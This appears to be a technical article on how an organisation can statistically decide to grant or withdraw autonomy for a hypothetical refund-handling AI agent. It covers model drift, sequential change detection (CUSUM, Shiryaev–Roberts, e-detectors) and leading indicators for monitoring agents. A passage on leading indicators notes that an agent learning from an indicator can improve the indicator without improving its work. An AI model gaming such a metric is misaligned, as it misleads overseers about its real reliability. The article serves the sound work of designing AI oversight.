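Most organisations send their requests to a model on a provider's computers, and faults there can degrade the answers. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report poor or inconsistent responses. Anthropic found three infrastructure bugs, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). In the worst hour, the service misrouted 16% of requests meant for one model, Sonnet 4. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists fixes for all the causes by 12 September and shows the incident closed on 17 September.

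Faults like these can be hard to see in an average. If 16% of the refund agent's requests had the bad state's error rate and the rest had the good state's, its overall error rate would be 0.164%, still below break-even.

### How often hosted models change

Customers often cannot tell that a model has changed. With ordinary software, a company chooses when to adopt a new version of a component. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that a hosted model may behave differently with no change in its version name or address. The concern dates back to at least 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, although those versions were openly different.

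*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often undisclosed changes happen. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider), recorded the probabilities each model gave to its possible first words, and looked for sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Rates varied from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI, though with 6.9 endpoint-years of data on OpenAI, a true rate of up to 0.43 a year can't be ruled out (by the rule of three, at 95% confidence). Two of the providers they contacted replied that they could not share details, and one of them, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

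Most of the changes in this count may have been harmless. The count leaves out small shifts, because Chauvin and colleagues set a high threshold to avoid mistaking noise for change. It also covers only part of the shop's problem, since the shop edits its own prompts and its customers' requests change.

### Gradual drift and effective sample size

Suppose the refund agent's error rate drifts randomly, rising or falling slightly between tasks. The shop learns something about the current rate from each new task, but the drift makes what it already knew less accurate. Eventually these two effects balance, and a longer record no longer improves the shop's estimate.

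Count each task as 1 if the agent makes a serious error and 0 if it does not. Let s² be the variance of one such outcome (variance is the average squared distance from the mean), let d² be the variance that drift adds to the error rate between tasks, and let V be the variance of the shop's estimate of the current rate. Drift raises V to V + d² before the next task. Independent pieces of information combine by adding the inverses of their variances, so once V has settled,

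1/V = 1/(V + d²) + 1/s²,

which rearranges to V(V + d²) = s²d². Since d² is tiny compared with V, this gives V ≈ s × d.

If the rate were constant, n fresh tasks would give an estimate with variance s²/n. Setting this equal to s × d gives the effective sample size, the number of fresh tasks that carry as much information about present reliability as the whole record does:

n ≈ s/d = √(s²/d²).

For the refund agent in its good state, s² is 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001. Suppose the change in its rate over 1,000 tasks has a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. Variances of independent steps add, so d² is 0.0005²/1,000 = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per task. The ratio s²/d² is about 4 million, and its square root is about 2,000.

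A record of any length therefore provides no more evidence than about 2,000 fresh tasks. The rule of three requires 3,000 clean tasks for a bound of 0.1%, so that standard is permanently out of reach. The lowest bound that a clean record can support is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, which is only slightly below the break-even rate of 0.2%. If the rate drifted by 0.067 points per 1,000 tasks, the cap would be 1,500 tasks, and any faster drift would put the break-even standard out of reach too.

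The approximation is rough at low error rates. It works best when the record contains many errors, but a good agent makes only about two in 2,000 tasks. It also assumes the rate can move freely in either direction, although a rate of 0.1% cannot fall by more than 0.1 points. At the cap, the shop's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.07 points, which is most of the rate. The figure of 2,000 is therefore only approximate.

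The cap also depends on how busy the agent is. If drift comes from outside events, such as supplier updates, it depends on how much time passes, not on how many tasks the agent does. A shop with 4,000 refunds a week and the same weekly drift would have a quarter of the drift variance per task, so its cap would be 4,000 refunds. That is twice the smaller shop's cap, but because the larger shop handles four times as many refunds, it covers one week of work instead of two.

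### Forgetting factors and windows

A simple way to allow for drift is to give old tasks less weight. Under exponential forgetting, the shop multiplies the weight of every past task by a fixed factor, slightly below 1, each time a new one comes in. With a factor of 0.9995, the total weight of an endless record is

1 + 0.9995 + 0.9995² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9995) = 2,000.

This is the same cap because, once V has settled, the best way to update the estimate is exponential forgetting with a factor of 0.9995. Each update moves the estimate towards the new outcome by a fraction V/s² of the gap, which here is 1/2,000, so the new estimate is 0.9995 times the old one plus 0.0005 times the latest outcome. A task loses half its weight after about 1,390 more tasks, or ten days.

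Forgetting increases the number of clean tasks an agent needs to meet a standard that is still within reach. After n clean tasks the total weight is 2,000 × (1 − 0.9995ⁿ), so reaching a weight of 1,500 takes about 2,770 clean tasks. An agent whose failure rate stayed at 0.1% would have a 6% chance of completing that many on the first attempt, compared with 22% for the 1,500 needed without forgetting.

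The alternative is a window, which counts the last n tasks equally and drops the rest. The variance of this average as an estimate of the current rate is about s²/n + nd²/3. The first term comes from chance and shrinks as the window grows, while the second comes from drift and increases. The best window for the refund agent is about 3,460 tasks, which give about as much information as 1,730 fresh ones, so a well-chosen window is nearly as good as forgetting. The plain average of the last 10,000 tasks is much worse, equivalent to only about 1,070 fresh ones. A shop that averages its agent's record over ten weeks therefore learns less about the current error rate than it would from the last two or three weeks.

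### Sudden drift and the 2.5% floor

Many of the changes described above were sudden. The simulated service agent changed within ten rounds, and the GPT-4o update took two days. To model a sudden change, suppose that before each task a good agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning bad, and that it then stays bad until somebody fixes it. At the shop's pace, the agent would stay good for ten weeks on average.

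Let h be this chance, let L be the likelihood ratio of a clean task, 0.995/0.999, and let o be the odds that the agent is bad. The chance of a change raises the odds to (o + h)/(1 − h), and a clean task then multiplies them by L. The odds stop falling when these two effects cancel:

o = L × (o + h)/(1 − h), which gives o = Lh/(1 − h − L) ≈ 0.0255.

As a probability, this is about 2.5%. Each clean task removes 0.4% of the existing doubt, and every task adds 0.01 percentage points of new doubt. The two are equal when the doubt is 0.01%/0.004 = 2.5%.

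| Clean tasks, starting from even odds | Chance of the bad state, no drift | Chance of the bad state, with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 500 | 12% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 4.3% |
| 2,000 | 0.03% | 2.5% |
| 5,000 | practically 0 | 2.5% |

However long an agent has gone without an error, there is still about a 2.5% chance that its reliability has already declined.

Drift hardly matters for a grant that the shop can reverse at no cost. The agent reaches the 25% line after 295 clean tasks, compared with 274 without drift. Drift matters much more when the grant is permanent. Without drift, the shop could grant autonomy for a year once the chance of the bad state fell to 0.26%. With drift, the chance can never fall that low. Even if the shop knew that the agent was good today, a permanent grant would lose about $116,000 on average, because the agent would spend most of the year in the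 bad state.

The floor rises roughly in proportion to the chance of a change. Chauvin and colleagues found undisclosed changes by the provider at a rate of 0.86 a year. If those were the only danger and every one turned the agent bad, the floor would be about 0.4%. If the agent turned bad about once in 1,000 tasks, or once a week, the floor would be 25%, which is too high for any clean record to justify letting it act.

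### Why some assumption about drift is unavoidable

Both caps rest on a guess about how the agent changes, and no method avoids making one. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, consider a tester who watches a series of successes and failures and wants to stop once the chance of failure on the next trial is below some limit. They call the problem "hopeless" if that chance can change arbitrarily between trials, because past results, even a million correct refunds, would then carry no information about the next one.

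Li and colleagues track the probability that the next test session will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen before. They can still give guarantees for this problem because a kind of failure no longer counts as new once it has been seen. The probability therefore can't rise as testing continues, and an upper limit that held earlier still holds now. Their method works like a series of bets that the probability is below a given level. If the probability is not below that level, the bets are unfavourable and a large win is unlikely, so a large win is strong evidence that the probability is below it. The tester can check the running total after every session and stop at any time without invalidating the guarantee.

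In a test on 5,001 recorded sessions of coding agents, with 538 distinct kinds of failure, it took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. This is a modest assurance for so much testing, and it holds only while the agent and its tasks stay the same.

An update can raise the refund agent's error rate, so the rate has no such one-way property. The shop therefore has to assume something about how the rate changes, such as how fast it drifts or how likely it is to change suddenly. The shop's own record is little help with either, because an agent that turns bad every ten weeks provides only about five changes a year to learn from, and the shop may miss some of them. Pooling data from many agents or endpoints, as Chauvin and colleagues did, helps, and so does controlling updates. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes automatic gates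 that test each update to a model and block it if it falls short. Where the provider allows this, the shop can choose when updates take effect, but serving faults and unfamiliar customers can still raise the error rate.

If the change is a known shift in the mix of tasks, the shop can correct for it. Li and colleagues weight each test by how common that kind of task will be in use, divided by how common it was in testing. Suppose warranty claims made up 10% of the refund agent's record and will make up 30% of its future work. Each claim in the record then counts three times, and every other task about 0.78 times. The weighted estimate is less precise because it depends more heavily on fewer tasks, so 1,000 tasks weighted this way provide about as much information as 690 fresh ones. The correction also provides no evidence about kinds of tasks that never appeared in the record.

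### What a new version inherits

When the provider replaces the model, the shop has to decide how much of the old version's record to count. The strictest policy is to count none of it. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent as soon as its provider releases a new model version, discarding the old baseline of normal behaviour and reinstating the agent only after it passes a fresh validation. It allows no exceptions for the two highest-risk tiers of agent.

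For the refund agent, this would take only two days of review and lose about $300 in savings if the new version turns out to be good. If the shop starts by treating that version as equally likely to be good or bad, about 300 clean tasks bring the chance that it is bad back under the 25% line. The shop could also be more selective about which updates trigger this review. After a long clean record, the chance of the bad state is 2.5%, and an update raises that chance above 25% only if the update has more than about a 23% chance of turning a good agent bad. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt is very unlikely to carry that much risk, but a new model from another supplier probably would.

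Starting again is far more expensive when the standard of proof is high. Makers of self-driving cars need many millions of miles of evidence and change their software constantly. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, used conservative Bayesian inference to work out what the old miles are worth. The assessor states a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one, whatever the old one's true failure rate is. The authors call this unconditional improvement. As before, ε is the strict target and p is the bound to demonstrate. Their theorem gives the guaranteed confidence in the new version after an endless clean record from the old version and n clean tasks from the new one:

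φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Before the new version has done anything, n is zero and the formula reduces to φ, so the old record can never make the assessor more confident in the new version than in the change itself.

The table applies this to the refund agent, with a target of 0.1% and a bound of 0.2%. It assumes that the shop is initially 50% sure that each version meets the target, and that reliability does not drift between updates.

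| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Clean tasks needed from the new version for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2,940 |
| 80% | 1,560 |
| 90% | 750 |
| 95% | 0 |

If the shop has 50% confidence in the change, the old record doesn't help, because the shop needs 2,940 clean tasks with or without it. At 90% confidence, the record reduces the number of tasks needed by about 2,200. These are best-case figures because they assume an endless clean record, which no real agent has.

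The condition "whatever the old one's true failure rate is" matters. If the assessor can say only that systems built like the new one usually turn out at least as safe as systems built like the old one, a longer clean record for the old system can lower confidence in the new one. In one example, guaranteed confidence in the new system rose until the old one had handled about 500 million demands without failure, then began to fall, because by then the old system was so good that it would have been hard to match.

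Which assumption is justified depends on the change. If the shop adds ordinary code that blocks any refund above the price of the order, and that code does nothing else, every refund the new version gets wrong would have gone wrong under the old version too. That supports assuming unconditional improvement, with a little doubt for bugs. A new model gives no such assurance. The negative flips that Sheng and Lu counted are cases where the new version fails and the old one did not, and they occurred even when the average improved. For a new model, the shop would have to base its confidence on how often similar updates have done harm. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also warn that a change made to improve performance need not improve safety.

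### Evidence that is valid but no longer applies

An agent or its surroundings can change without a new version number. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a system that bases an agent's permissions on evidence, such as test results, and counts that evidence only while it is both valid and applicable. A test result is valid if it is genuine and still in date. It is applicable if the agent and its surroundings still meet the conditions under which the result was obtained.

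In Shajari's example, a company has tested a trading agent in calm markets and lets it trade alone. The market then becomes chaotic. The agent has not changed and the test results are still valid for calm markets, but they don't apply to the new conditions. The system might cut the agent's trading limits, require a person to approve each trade or restrict the agent to recommendations, without anyone having to show that the agent has become unsafe. It can expand the agent's permissions again if new evidence supports doing so.

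The system also records which conditions each piece of evidence depends on, so one change doesn't have to invalidate all of it. If the refund shop starts to accept warranty claims, its record still applies to ordinary returns, and only the new claims have to go back to review. A trade approved under the old limit may still be in the queue when the limit falls, so the system checks again just before the trade goes through and rejects it if the approval is out of date.

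Shajari tested these rules in simulated trading, which showed that the software follows the rules but not that the rules prevent harm. The rules also treat evidence as either applicable or not, while under the theorem on old and new versions a record can keep part of its value. The system can respond only to changes it observes, so a silent update by the provider would leave the old evidence looking applicable.

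Agents that learn on the job are the hardest case. Shajari's rule is that an agent should not automatically keep its permissions after learning something that bears on what it may do. But an agent with a growing memory changes a little with every task, so its record never describes one fixed version, and re-testing after each change would never end. For such an agent, it is more practical to treat learning as another source of drift and give less weight to older tasks.

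## Detecting a decline in time to withdraw autonomy

An employee reviews every refund while the shop decides whether the agent is good enough to work alone. Once the agent works alone, the shop needs an alarm that goes off soon after the agent's reliability declines and rarely before then. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes a decision maker who watches a sequence of observations whose behaviour changes at an unknown moment. The detection delay is the number of tasks between a decline and the alarm. A false alarm goes off when reliability has not declined.

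Wald's sequential test is the wrong tool for detecting a decline because it assumes that the agent stays in one state. If the shop kept the test's score running, a long good record would hide a later decline. A good agent gains about 0.0024 points a task, so after 10,000 tasks its score would be near 24. If the agent then turned bad, the score would fall by about 0.0041 points a task and would take about 5,900 tasks, with about 30 serious errors, to get back to zero.

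The two problems also need different measures of error. A test ends, so it can have a fixed chance of a wrong verdict, such as 5%. An alarm operates for as long as the agent does, and if a short run of errors can set it off, a good agent will eventually trigger it by chance. The usual measure for an alarm is therefore the average number of tasks between false alarms.

### From the factory to CUSUM

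The first methods came from factories. Shewhart's control chart raises an alarm when the latest measurement falls outside fixed limits, regardless of all earlier measurements. For refunds, where each outcome is either clean or a serious error, such a chart could only raise an alarm at every error or never.

Girshick and Rubin (1952), in *A Bayes Approach to a Quality Control Model*, instead looked for the inspection and repair rule that maximizes income. They modelled a machine with four states, two of them states of repair, and known probabilities of moving between them. *Remarks on Bayesian Control Charts* (2017) restates their optimal rule for the case where every item is inspected at no cost, which is to stop and repair the machine when the probability that it is in the bad state, given the results so far, exceeds a limit. The shop's 25% line is a rule of this kind. To use it, the shop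 has to know how often its agent turns bad.

Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, of 1954 does without that knowledge. For the refund agent it works as follows.

1. Start a score at zero.
2. After a serious error, add ln(0.005/0.001) = 1.609. After a clean task, subtract ln(0.999/0.995) = 0.00401.
3. If the score falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the score reaches a threshold b.

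In symbols, with L for the likelihood ratio of the latest task,

new score = max(0, old score + ln L).

This is Wald's score with the sign reversed and a floor at zero. The floor prevents the agent from building up credit that later errors would have to cancel. The score is the strongest evidence for a decline that the shop can find by trying every possible starting point. Page wanted a chart that was easy to use and worked well, and did not prove that this one was the best.

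### What Shiryaev, Lorden and Moustakides proved

Shiryaev (1963), in *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems*, looked for the rule with the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm. In the standard version of the problem, the change has the same small chance h of happening before each task. The statistic is the probability that it has already happened, which in odds form follows

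new odds = L × (old odds + h)/(1 − h).

This calculation gave the 2.5% floor on doubt about the refund agent. The optimal rule is to raise the alarm when the probability that the change has happened reaches a fixed limit. If the limit is 90%, at most 10% of alarms are false. Shiryaev also solved a version in which the change comes after a long steady period and the constraint is the average time between false alarms.

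If h is unknown but very small, dividing the odds by h and letting h shrink to zero gives the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic:

new R = L × (old R + 1), starting from zero.

*An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) calls Girshick and Rubin's procedure a precursor of this one. This procedure's false alarms are easy to control. While the agent is good, the average of L is 0.999 × (0.995/0.999) + 0.001 × 5 = 1, so R rises by an average of one per task. If the alarm is set to go off when R reaches 50,000, it will therefore go off for a good agent after at least 50,000 tasks on average.

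Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, made no assumption about when the change comes. Lorden judged each rule by its average delay in detecting a change that comes at the worst possible moment, after the least helpful possible record, and compared only rules with at least a given average time between false alarms. By this criterion, the delay of Page's CUSUM rule approaches the best possible as false alarms become rarer. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal even when false alarms are not rare.

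CUSUM is slowest to detect a decline when its score is at zero as the decline begins. A long run without errors leaves the score at zero, so a decline takes longest to detect in the agent that has looked best. The proof also assumes that outcomes are independent, that the change is sudden, and that the error rates before and after it are known. An organisation can seldom be sure of any of these.

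### How short the delay can be

The delay depends on how much each task reveals. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this as the average of ln L when the agent is bad:

0.005 × 1.609 − 0.995 × 0.00401 ≈ 0.00406 per task.

A bad agent's CUSUM score climbs by this much per task on average. The chance that luck alone takes a good agent's score up to b shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−b), so false alarms that are T tasks apart call for a threshold of about ln T. This gives the classic bound. As false alarms become very rare, no rule can have a worst-case delay shorter than about

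ln T / (information per task).

Suppose the shop wants at most one false alarm per 50,000 tasks, or about one a year. By Lorden's analysis, a threshold of ln 50,000 = 10.8 guarantees this. Detecting the decline then takes about 10.8/0.00406, or nearly 2,700 tasks, during which the agent makes about 13 serious errors. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 570 tasks to the delay, because the threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of tasks per false alarm.

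However, the shop can achieve a shorter delay than 2,700 tasks. The bound describes a limit, and one false alarm in 50,000 tasks is not close to that limit when each task provides so little information. By direct calculation, a good agent would set off an alarm at this threshold only about once in 35 million tasks, or once in more than 600 years. If the shop lowers the threshold to 4.3, false alarms do come about once in 50,000 tasks, and the delay falls to about 970 tasks, or five serious errors. Three errors within about 130 tasks, or four within about 530, then set off the alarm.

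The formula is inaccurate here mainly because it assumes that any task could trigger a false alarm. The score can reach the threshold only when the agent makes a serious error, and a good agent makes only about 50 serious errors in 50,000 tasks. Replacing ln 50,000 with ln 50 gives about 960 tasks, which is close to the direct calculation.

All these delays assume that the shop learns the outcome of every task. If it reviews only a random tenth of them and hears nothing about the rest, the alarm with the guaranteed threshold takes about 27,000 tasks, or half a year. Adjusting the threshold to the smaller sample helps a great deal. With one false alarm a year, the shop would need about 460 reviewed tasks, which take nearly five weeks to collect. (A company with many agents and few reviewers must also choose which agents to sample, which is a separate problem.)

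### An alarm at the break-even point

Allowing one false alarm a year is a convention, like the 5% error probabilities in Wald's test. The shop could instead withdraw autonomy when q, the probability that the agent is in the bad state, reaches the break-even 25%. We again assume that a good agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning bad before each task.

After a long clean run, q is at its floor of 2.5%, or odds of 0.0255. One serious error multiplies the odds by five, to 0.128. That is a probability of 11%, so the agent keeps its autonomy. A second serious error takes the odds past the alarm threshold of 1/3 only if they are still above about 0.067 when it happens. The odds take about 230 clean tasks to fall to that level, so the second error sets off the alarm only if it comes within about that many tasks of the first.

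A bad agent makes a serious error every 200 tasks on average, and there is a 69% chance that another follows within 230 tasks. The expected delay is therefore about 200 + 200/0.69, or 490 tasks. A good agent makes an error every 1,000 tasks, with a 21% chance that another follows within 230 tasks, so the average gap between false alarms is about 1,000 + 1,000/0.21, or 5,800 tasks. Three errors spread over a longer stretch can also set off the alarm. Including these cases lowers the figures to about 470 and 5,000 tasks, so the shop would have a false alarm about every five weeks.

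| Alarm | Average tasks between false alarms | Average delay after a sudden decline |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, threshold 10.8 | about 35 million | about 2,600 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts, threshold 50,000 | about 85,000 | about 1,300 |
| CUSUM, threshold 4.3 | about 50,000 | about 970 |
| Probability of the bad state reaches 25% | about 5,000 | about 470 |

The first two thresholds are set to guarantee at least 50,000 tasks between false alarms. Shiryaev–Roberts stays much closer to that figure and detects a decline with half the delay.

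Most alarms at the break-even point are false. The agent stays good for 10,000 tasks on average, long enough for two false alarms before each real decline. An alarm only sends the agent back to review, and after two errors it takes at most about 180 clean tasks to bring q below 25% again. A shop that treated every alarm as proof of a fault would soon stop believing them. Whether the shorter delay is worth the extra interruptions depends on how much delay and interruptions each cost the shop.

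The break-even rule works badly when the shop reviews only some tasks. If it reviews a tenth of them, the agent has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning bad between one reviewed task and the next. The floor on q then rises from 2.5% to almost 25%, so even a sample with no errors barely justifies letting the agent act, and a single error sets off the alarm.

### Gradual declines and declines of unknown size

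The example so far assumes the shop knows that a bad agent errs on 0.5% of its tasks. CUSUM with these settings is slow to catch smaller declines, because the score tends to rise only if the error rate is above about 0.25%.

| Error rate after a sudden decline | Average delay, CUSUM with threshold 4.3 |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | about 3,600 tasks |
| 0.3% | about 2,400 tasks |
| 0.5% | about 970 tasks |
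| 2% | about 160 tasks |

Like Wald's test, CUSUM is weakest when the failure rate is near break-even, where a wrong decision about autonomy costs the shop least. A gradual decline passes through this range before it becomes serious. If the failure rate climbs steadily from 0.1% to 0.5% over 10,000 tasks, it crosses the break-even rate of 0.2% after 2,500 tasks, but the CUSUM score does not tend to rise until after 3,750.

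The traditional remedy is the generalised likelihood ratio. For every possible starting point of the decline, the shop works out the error rate since then and calculates how much better that rate explains the outcomes than the old rate does. It raises the alarm if the largest of these improvements passes a threshold. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, say that this often works well in practice but has several drawbacks. The computation grows with the length of the record. Looking only at a recent window solves that, but the best window length depends on the size of the decline, which is unknown. Most versions also assume a particular family of distributions and guarantee their false alarm rate only in the limit.

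The normal error rate may also be unknown. *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* (Mei, 2006) reverses the usual problem by fixing the detection delay for one specified bad state and then making false alarms as rare as possible. This suits an organisation that knows which error rate it cannot tolerate better than it knows its normal one. For example, the shop could require its alarm to detect a 0.5% error rate within 1,000 tasks on average and accept whatever false alarms result.

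Shin and colleagues' own answer, the e-detector, keeps the guarantee on false alarms without a full model of the data. An e-detector is a running score M, never negative, with the following property. As long as there has been no change, and whatever stopping rule the observer uses,

average of M at the stop ≤ average number of observations before the stop.

If the alarm goes off when M reaches 50,000, the left side is at least 50,000, so the average time to a false alarm must be too. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is an e-detector. It works like the total value of a series of bets, where before every task you bet a new $1 that the agent has just turned bad. A serious error multiplies the value of each bet by five, and a clean task multiplies it by 0.996. If the error rate is 0.1% or lower, the bets don't gain value on average, so the guarantee covers every such rate and the shop doesn't need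 to know the true one. The outcomes don't have to be independent either, as long as the chance of an error on the next task, given everything so far, never exceeds 0.1% while the agent is good.

An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the shop can combine several when it doesn't know how large a decline will be. It can run one for a decline to 0.3%, one for 0.5% and one for 2%, and set off the alarm when their average reaches 50,000. Any one of them can trigger the alarm alone by reaching three times that threshold. For a decline to 0.5%, averaging therefore adds at most about ln 3/0.00406, or 270 tasks, to the delay.

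Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on a basketball team, the Cleveland Cavaliers. They looked for a change in the team's average result, from losing by at least a point to winning by more than a point. They assumed only that no game's margin would exceed 80 points. The alarm, set to go off falsely at most once per 1,000 games on average, went off in the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

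*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) presents a method that needs even less prior knowledge, because nobody has to specify in advance which behaviour is normal and which is bad. For the refund agent, the method would bet against every possible constant error rate and raise the alarm only when all of those bets had succeeded, since no single rate would then fit the record. Saha and Ramdas prove that the delay is close to the shortest possible if the change comes late enough for the record to show what was normal before. This condition is unavoidable. The alarm will miss an agent that has been bad since its first task, because that agent has not changed, and it will also go off when an agent improves.

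Generality can also slow detection when errors are rare. One of Saha and Ramdas's detectors uses only the size of the shift in the average and a limit on how widely outcomes can vary. With the standard limit for outcomes between 0 and 1, the refund agent's decline would provide about 0.00003 units of information per task, less than a hundredth of the 0.00406 available to a method that takes the rarity of errors into account. The same paper describes a detector for bounded outcomes that adapts better, and a shop should prefer one of that kind.

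In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping in POMDPs*, Cooper and Meyn (2025) train software to learn the alarm rule from examples. They penalize late alarms in proportion to the delay and early ones in proportion to how early they are, because an alarm shortly before a change does little harm. In some of their simulations, a learned rule that combined several CUSUM scores did better than a threshold on any one of them. A single shop would see too few declines to train such a rule, but a supplier with thousands of customers might see enough.

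### Does the change make the decision wrong?

All of these methods test for change, but an agent's surroundings change constantly, and most changes don't affect how much autonomy it should have. If the refund agent's error rate tripled from 0.05% to 0.15%, a sensitive detector would eventually flag the increase, but the shop should still let the agent act because the rate would be below 0.2%.

*Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) tests for this directly. Its three-step method, RADAR, estimates how much worse an existing decision now is than the best one available.

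1. Infer what the decision maker cares about, by finding the priorities under which the original decision was the best choice at the time.
2. Use half of the recent data to work out the best decision under present conditions.
3. Use the other half to estimate how much worse the old decision performs, and call for a new one if the gap exceeds a set tolerance by more than chance would explain.

Monitoring only losses can miss such a gap. Suppose the refund agent's overall error rate stays at 0.1%, but all the errors now fall on warranty claims, which make up a tenth of its work. Its average loss is still $1 a task, so an alarm on total losses would not go off. But reviewing only the warranty claims would now prevent every error at a cost of 20 cents a task, averaged over all tasks. Full autonomy is therefore the wrong decision, because it costs 80 cents a task more than reviewing those claims.

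One experiment involved dividing capacity among clothing, footwear and accessories, with product pictures representing demand. When the pictures changed but the share of each group did not, RADAR signaled that a new decision was needed in 6% of trials at the largest shift in the main results. Two ordinary tests for a change in the data did so in every trial. When the change made the old allocation wrong, RADAR detected it 68% of the time, compared with 66% for a general test for any change in the data and 4% for a test that tracked the cost of the existing decision.

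Zheng and colleagues also applied RADAR to the Atlanta police department's patrol map, which groups 78 beats into six zones. The map was in use from December 2011 to March 2019. In June 2016, RADAR first signalled that the map was out of date, while an ordinary change detector was over its threshold at every check. The replacement map reduced workload imbalance by 43%, so a better map existed by 2019. This supports RADAR's alarm but does not prove that the timing was right, since nobody tried a new map in 2016.

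The refund shop can skip the first step because it knows its costs. Many organisations have never written theirs down, and a past decision may reveal little about them. If a company lets an agent with a 0.1% error rate act alone when review costs $2, the company must think that an error costs less than $2,000. If the rate rises to 0.15%, autonomy is still right only if an error costs less than about $1,330. Observing more refunds won't show whether it does, so somebody has to estimate the cost of an error. Zheng and colleagues call such cases indeterminate.

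RADAR also depends on a correct description of the decision problem, and it may fail to raise an alarm simply because there is too little data. Its version for continuous monitoring does not yet correct for the number of times it checks, so it lacks CUSUM's guarantee on the time between false alarms. For now, it is better used as a second test after an ordinary alarm than as the only test.

### Leading indicators

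Serious errors are rare, so any alarm based on them is slow. An organisation can also watch more common events that tend to increase before or along with serious errors, such as near misses (errors that a later safeguard catches), interruptions by users and corrections by staff.

Suppose ordinary code blocks any refund above the price of the order, and the agent attempts such a refund on 1% of tasks in the good state and 5% in the bad state. The ratio is the same as for serious errors, but the events are ten times as common. Each task then provides

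0.05 × ln 5 + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.0413

units of information, about ten times as much as before. With the cautious threshold of 10.8, the delay falls from nearly 2,700 tasks to about 260. On average, the agent would make only one or two serious errors in that time.

But the indicator may stop tracking serious errors. After a model update, the agent might check the order price, so that blocked refunds disappear, but still approve returns it should refuse. Staff who have come to trust the agent may interrupt it less even if it has not improved. Feedback can even reward errors, as when an unreasonable refund received a high rating in the simulation of a service agent with a memory. An indicator is especially unreliable if the agent learns from it, because the agent can then improve the indicator without improving its work.

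This makes a rise in near misses more useful than a fall. If near misses rise, the shop can review more refunds for a few days to find out whether serious errors have risen too. If serious errors have not risen, the shop has only done a little extra work. If near misses fall, the agent may have improved, or the indicator may have stopped working. The shop cannot tell which from the count alone, so a fall is a poor reason to grant more autonomy.

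The shop can guard against a broken indicator by also keeping the slower alarm for serious errors. Averaging an e-detector for near misses with one for serious errors preserves the guarantee on false alarms. This adds at most about 17 tasks to the delay when the indicator works. If the indicator fails, the combined alarm still goes off in response to serious errors, about 170 tasks later than the serious-error alarm would have alone.

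Finding out that the indicator has failed takes much longer. If near misses used to precede half of all serious errors, the odds of ten serious errors in a row without one would be about 1 in 1,000, so such a run would show that the link had broken. But a good agent takes about 10,000 tasks to make ten serious errors, and by then the shop may well have changed the model again. A quicker check is to give the agent test refunds with known answers, including some that should trigger the safeguard and some that should get past it. Running these after every update would show within hours whether blocked refunds still rise and fall with serious errors.

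## The costs of acting too late, and why the two thresholds differ

How soon the shop should act on an alarm depends on what it loses by acting too early or too late. The usual advice is to grant autonomy slowly and withdraw it quickly, and some recent designs build this into the software that controls an agent's permissions. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), the user fixes a ceiling on the agent's authority at the start. Below the ceiling, authority rises only on evidence and falls more easily than it rises. No track record can raise the ceiling. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes lending authority for a limited time. An agent that needs more than its small baseline takes out a lease and drops back to the baseline when the lease expires. The lease costs more the more power the agent holds.

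The case for the rule assumes that unreviewed errors do more harm than skipping review does good, that harm is harder to reverse than delay, and that withdrawing autonomy causes little disruption. Each assumption holds for only some agents, and each supports a different part of the rule. If withdrawing autonomy is disruptive, the shop should be slow to withdraw it as well as slow to grant it.

### Unequal costs give one threshold

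Withdrawing the refund agent's autonomy too late costs the shop $3 a task, while granting it too late costs only $1. The shop therefore needs to be 75% sure that the agent is good to let it work autonomously, rather than the 50% that equal costs would require.

But if switching is free, the same 25% line applies in both directions. Unequal costs make the threshold strict without splitting it in two.

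Even with a single threshold, grants will still be slower than withdrawals, because evidence that an agent is reliable builds up more slowly than evidence that it isn't. From even odds, the agent needs 274 clean tasks to earn autonomy, but two errors close together can be enough to lose it. An organisation whose agents gain autonomy slowly and lose it quickly may therefore be using only one threshold.

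The premise also depends on how much an error costs. If each error costs $500, autonomy gains the shop $1.50 per task in the good state and loses it 50 cents per task in the bad state, so granting autonomy late costs three times as much per task as withdrawing it late.

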